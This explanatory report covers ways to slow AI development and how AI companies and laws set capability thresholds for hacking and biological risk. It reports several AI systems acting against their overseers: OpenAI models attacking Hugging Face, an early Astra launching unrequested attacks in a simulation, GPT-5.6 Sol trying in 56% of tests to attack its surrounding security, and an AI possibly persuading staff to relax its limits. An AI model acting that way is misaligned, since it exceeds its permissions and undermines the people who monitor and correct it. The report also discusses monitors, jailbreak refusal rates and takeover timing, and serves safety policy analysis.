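*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes several ways to slow AI development. Carlsmith, who wrote it, works at Anthropic but writes for himself. A company that is ahead of its rivals can use its lead to work on safety, which he calls "burning a lead". This requires nobody else's consent, but a company four months ahead gains only four months. A company could also drop out of the race and publish safety research for others to use, though the others would carry on. Regulation could slow all the companies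 in one country. He is fairly pessimistic about that, but more hopeful than he is about international agreements, which are harder to reach and could concentrate power over AI in very few hands.

Carlsmith doubts that countries are bound to race. Suppose, using Carlsmith's numbers, that the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. As invented values for this example, suppose you value a world led by your country at 100, a world led by the rival at 50, a shared one at 75, and extinction at zero. If the rival rushes, your expected value is 0.5 × 100 = 50 if you rush and win, but only 0.4 × 50 = 20 if you hold back. If the rival holds back, your expected value is 50 if you rush and 0.9 × 75 = 67.5 if you hold back too.

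Each country does best by matching the other, so both would have an interest in keeping an agreement. It fails if either government thinks the risk is imaginary or expects the other to cheat.

Precautions can also lengthen the interval without slowing development. Greenblatt's concession applied to a world that trusts its AI and takes no strong countermeasures. Close monitoring, limited internet access and a habit of investigating small failures all make a takeover harder, so an AI must be more reliable to succeed. In the timing model, raising the success rate it needs from 80% to 99% adds about eight doublings, or 32 months at the current pace. The exact figure is unreliable, for the reasons that apply to the bottom row of the table. But precautions against an AI that is barely capable of escape could add more time than any single company's lead provides.

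If the tools come first, a longer interval also gives criminals more time to use them. During a pause on new models, people would keep using the existing ones and get better at it. The beginners in the laboratory trial had only eight weeks, with four hours of training in how to use AI.

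## How companies and laws set thresholds where ability grows gradually

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks that describe how they will decide whether a model needs safety precautions. Each decision has to be yes or no, but the abilities the companies worry about mostly improve gradually.

### From a rising score to a decision

A typical framework turns a gradual ability into a decision in five steps.

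1. *Name a dangerous ability*, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help.
2. *Choose tests that stand in for it.* A company can't let its model attack a real bank, so it uses practice networks and hacking puzzles.
3. *Set an alert level below the point of danger*, to leave time to react.
4. *Decide.* Staff weigh the scores and the opinions of experts, and senior people rule on whether the model has crossed the line.
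5. *Apply safeguards*, such as tighter security, filters on what users can ask, or a limit on who gets access.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) adds that a good framework pairs each danger level with a measurable standard for safeguards, and that a company should pause if it can't meet that standard. METR compared the twelve frameworks in 2025 and found that nine had capability thresholds and eight gave conditions for halting development.

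The alert level is hard to set because progress is uneven. Suppose a company tests its models every three months, considers a score of 80% on a hacking test dangerous, and expects scores to rise by five points a month. An alert at 65% should give it enough warning. But Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's score on one set of hacking puzzles rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November with a newer model. If the company in the example had seen the same scores, it would have had no alert in August and a model four points below the danger level in November.

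### Three companies' wording

Anterola and colleagues compared the thresholds at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as they stood in July 2026. In shortened form, they were:

| Company | Hacking | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, lower level ("High") | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finding and exploiting useful flaws | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 |
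| OpenAI, upper level ("Critical") | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the laboratory work itself |
| Google DeepMind | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
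| Anthropic | None | Two levels, for known and for new weapons |

OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its thresholds by how much harm would follow. A model that can automate attacks that victims easily block would meet OpenAI's lower hacking level but might not meet Google DeepMind's.

In its earlier policy, Anthropic described dangerous hacking skills but said the exact threshold was "not clear at present". The February 2026 version no longer covered hacking. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack exercise. Anthropic's policy did not require a response, though the company could still take precautions voluntarily. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the exercise less often, but OpenAI classed it as High, which made safeguards compulsory.

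Few companies set numerical thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists one exception, a small company called Magic. One of Magic's thresholds is met if a model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find new flaws or break critical infrastructure.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise its framework. In late October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still cited the definitions from April 2025. OpenAI had changed the procedure around them by November, when its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before each stage, from training to internal use to public release. The company had also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough.

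### How OpenAI reached "Critical"

OpenAI's decisions about hacking in 2026 show how a framework works in practice. After its models' puzzle scores jumped, the company began planning as though every new model might reach High. In February 2026 it treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High for the first time. It did so as a precaution, without definitive proof that the model met the definition. The company added stronger safeguards with each later launch, including training models to refuse harmful requests and using classifiers, programs that look for signs of misuse.

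On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites only a few days of internal tests and expert opinions. The company paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model's written reasoning whenever it worked as an agent.

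OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was on hold. These measures were partly a response to the attack on Hugging Face in July by other OpenAI models. If the monitoring system detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

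OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra met the Critical definition. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws nobody had known about.
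- With experts directing the tests, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer underneath.
- It also combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

This is impressive evidence, but the definition requires unknown flaws in "many" critical systems, and the announcement describes only one browser and one operating system in detail. A company that wanted to delay could have argued that two was not many. OpenAI used its discretion cautiously here, but it also used it to decide that its own safeguards were good enough, and it began releasing Astra two days later.

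Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If ten such attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would get past the newer model is

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

For the older model it would be over 99%. OpenAI therefore used classifiers and monitoring as well as refusals, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced hacking skills.

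OpenAI also tested what Astra would do on its own initiative. It gave models nearly impossible hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. But an early version of Astra carried out unrequested attacks in AISI's simulation. The two tests used different situations and perhaps different versions of the model, but anyone who had seen only OpenAI's result would have been too confident that Astra wouldn't attack unasked.

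By late October a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra, had also reached Critical. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI offered it to ordinary subscribers, with Astra's protections, at half the price of its predecessor. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes a third model, which OpenAI released on 5 November only to vetted security professionals. OpenAI made very different decisions about access to models with the same rating because it was judging the safeguards as well as the ability.

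### Anthropic's two levels for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic's lower level, CB-1, applies to models that significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The upper level, CB-2, applies to models that significantly help stronger groups, such as a moderately funded team with experts, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The split is sensible because a beginner may need help with every step, while an expert may need only one new idea.

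Anthropic provisionally treated CB-1 as crossed starting with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In April 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.7 had not crossed CB-2, the higher threshold, but Anterola and colleagues found that the company had trouble with its own wording. Anthropic wrote that the CB-2 definition, taken "at face value", already fitted many models because they give expert teams significant help. It said this literal reading missed the risk it cared about, and that it would probably revise the text. The company may well be right, but outsiders can't hold it to a threshold if it decides afterwards what the words mean.

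Anthropic had also used a numerical threshold. In trials, it compared the laboratory plans people wrote with and without a model's help, and treated a doubling of their scores as a warning sign. Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, while Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful. The trials were small, so neither the gap between 1.97 and 2 nor the later drop means anything by itself. As of April 2026, Anthropic's policy instead calls for a "compelling argument" that the model does not significantly raise the chance of catastrophe. The policy doesn't fix the tests in advance.

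### Measuring harm instead of ability

Anterola and colleagues propose that all companies measure hacking risk by expected harm. For each type of attack,

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The harm due to AI is the difference between this figure with the model and without it. The researchers then multiply this difference by an exposure factor that depends on who can use the model. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through the company's servers. It is lower if only approved customers have access, and can be higher if the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), since anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards.

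Suppose criminals attempt a certain fraud 10,000 times a year, succeed 1% of the time and cause $1 million of damage with each success. That comes to $100 million a year. With a new model available to everyone, they make 20,000 attempts and succeed 3% of the time, which comes to $600 million. The model adds $500 million. If the rule allows at most $200 million of added harm, the decision depends on the release:

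| Who can use the model | Exposure factor | Added harm per year | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with published weights | 3 | $1.5 billion | No |
| Anyone, through the company | 1 | $500 million | No |
| Approved customers only | 0.1 | $50 million | Yes |

The same model can be within the limit or over it, depending on who can access it. Approved access is within the limit only if it keeps the exposure factor at 0.4 or less, so an auditor should check whether it does. If criminals can easily buy stolen accounts, the third row is wrong.

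The researchers estimate that public access to a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the world's cybercrime losses. To keep the added losses below $1 billion a year, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. The researchers say their inputs are their own illustrative guesses. The starting figure of $500 billion a year in cybercrime losses without AI could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the exposure factors have no published source.

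They also leave out the help AI gives defenders. About 73% of the added harm comes from common crimes such as phishing (emails that trick people into giving up passwords), where the researchers think defensive AI is most advanced. If defenders prevented all of that harm, about $18 billion would remain. So the conclusion that public access adds more than $1 billion in harm is fairly robust within the model, but the conclusions about approved customers depend heavily on the guesses.

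Thresholds are harder to set for biological attacks. There have been practically no sophisticated ones in modern times, so nobody can observe how many people would try, how often they would succeed or how many would die. Anterola and colleagues therefore decline to give a number. They say only that a future rule should mainly measure help with the steps where attackers now fail, such as getting materials and spreading the agent. If planning already succeeds 90% of the time, perfecting it would raise the overall chance of success by only a ninth, while perfecting a step that succeeds 5% of the time could multiply that chance by 20.

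For hacking, the researchers also suggest a simpler trigger that needs no estimate of harm. A model must have stronger safeguards if it can complete AISI's 32-step attack within a fixed computing budget and number of attempts. To avoid acting on a fluke, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. But with the interval they chose, a single success is enough to meet this requirement. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 40% chance of triggering the rule in ten attempts and a 79% chance in 30. Even a threshold of "more than zero" therefore depends on how many attempts somebody chooses to run.

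### What the laws define

California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act both require developers to address catastrophic risks. They define these as risks of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This is an exact line, but it concerns harm. A court can count the victims after a disaster, whereas a company deciding about a release has to predict them. (The $68 billion estimate isn't directly comparable, because it adds up many small crimes over a year and the law is concerned with single incidents.)

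The laws leave the prediction largely to the companies. The European Union's code of practice for advanced AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the code doesn't define the term and that experts don't agree on what it should mean. Under SB-53, a company must publish a safety framework and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of it. There is no fine for having a weaker framework than a competitor's, so companies have a reason to make modest and vague commitments.

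### The case against these lines

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores are based on documents, so a company could behave better or worse than its score, and several frameworks have changed since. But the specific criticisms are still relevant. Companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, often without saying who would decide. They called risks "severe" or "acceptable" without defining either word.

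Jackson and colleagues' paper on hacking thresholds criticises companies for relying on ability tests with little evidence of how the results relate to real attacks. A high score may mean little if attackers already have good tools, and a low score may be falsely reassuring if the test leaves out something attackers need. Scores also depend on the test conditions.

A threshold can also be set in the wrong place. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's post about the April 2025 definitions, calls the High threshold for hacking vague and points out that it requires "automating" attacks. AI might make human hackers far more dangerous well before it automates their work. The post also says that the Critical threshold "sounds extremely high". OpenAI declared that threshold crossed less than a year and a half after publishing it, so it can be a mistake to put off preparing for a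 level because it seems remote.

No company can yet set a precise threshold for loss of control, partly because people disagree about what the phrase covers. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared many definitions. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal covers any AI that operates beyond the scope its operators intended. The attack on Hugging Face would clearly count, and the café manager Mona's decision to stop ordering fresh food might also count if the bill is read literally. A statement by scientists meeting in Shanghai covers only AI that is outside anyone's control and poses catastrophic risks, and neither case meets that definition.

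Stix and colleagues sort such events into three degrees by how severe they are and how hard they are to stop, but say the boundaries are not exact. They do not say how capable an AI must be to cause each one. They advise controlling what a system is used for, what it can access and what it has permission to do. These limits can be precise even if nobody understands the system's abilities. OpenAI, for instance, now thinks that the most advanced models should have no live internet access during training. A rule like this is easy to check, although a sufficiently capable model might find a way around it or persuade somebody to relax it.

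### Why a rule may need a line anyway

A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is useful even though a road doesn't suddenly become dangerous at 51, because drivers know what to do and the police don't have to argue with each of them about what is safe. A threshold for AI is useful in the same way. Without one, a company under pressure to release a model can always say that it is only slightly more capable than the last one. Ten small increases like this could add up to a large one without anyone having decided to allow it.

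OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, argues that common standards would let developers take precautions without losing ground to less cautious competitors. It proposes a series of thresholds, and a developer could pass each one only after showing that its safeguards are sufficient. The first would concern whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

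Speed limits work because everyone agrees on how to measure speed, but there is no agreed measure of AI ability. OpenAI's main candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers the figures hard to compare between companies. The figures also don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning, and outsiders can't verify the ones OpenAI has published.

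Perplexity is a single score for the whole model, so it also doesn't show whether the model is better at mathematical proofs or at hacking. OpenAI would use it alongside other tests, gives no number for the first threshold, and accepts that applying the standards will take judgement. The speed-limit argument shows why a threshold is useful, but a threshold can still be inaccurate if ability is measured badly.

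### Acting too early and acting too late

How much evidence a company should wait for depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose precautions cost E if the model turns out to be harmless, and waiting costs L if it turns out to be dangerous. If p is the probability that it is dangerous, acting now is cheaper on average when

p > E / (E + L)

If a needless delay costs $200 million and a missed danger costs $10 billion, the company should act once the probability that the danger is real exceeds about 2%. If a missed danger would cost only $1 billion, the company can wait until that probability reaches about 17%. This is a good argument for acting on "cannot rule out", as OpenAI did in August, instead of waiting for proof.

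Acting early has drawbacks, though. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. It also warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including the work of people defending networks. Such interruptions can make the world less safe. CNA reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has started to fix them. If OpenAI had not allowed the model to be used, those flaws might have stayed open for criminals to find. Frequent false alarms may also lead people to ignore later warnings.

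Acting late does more harm when the company can't undo its decision. The critic of OpenAI's 2025 framework thinks misuse is a fairly small worry for models that stay on the company's servers, because small abuses will probably come to light first and the company can then withdraw the model. But it can't withdraw published weights, and nobody can recall a virus that has begun to spread. Limits should therefore be stricter in those cases, even if the model is no more capable.

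For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on the rate of progress. A model would cross it by making AI advance at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. Outsiders could check this against public test scores, and the researchers think the threshold fits the existing wording at all three companies. But it can take effect only after those three months, when developers would already have made at least 15 months of ordinary progress. That is longer than a 14-month interval between AI becoming a useful tool and AI robustly pursuing goals.
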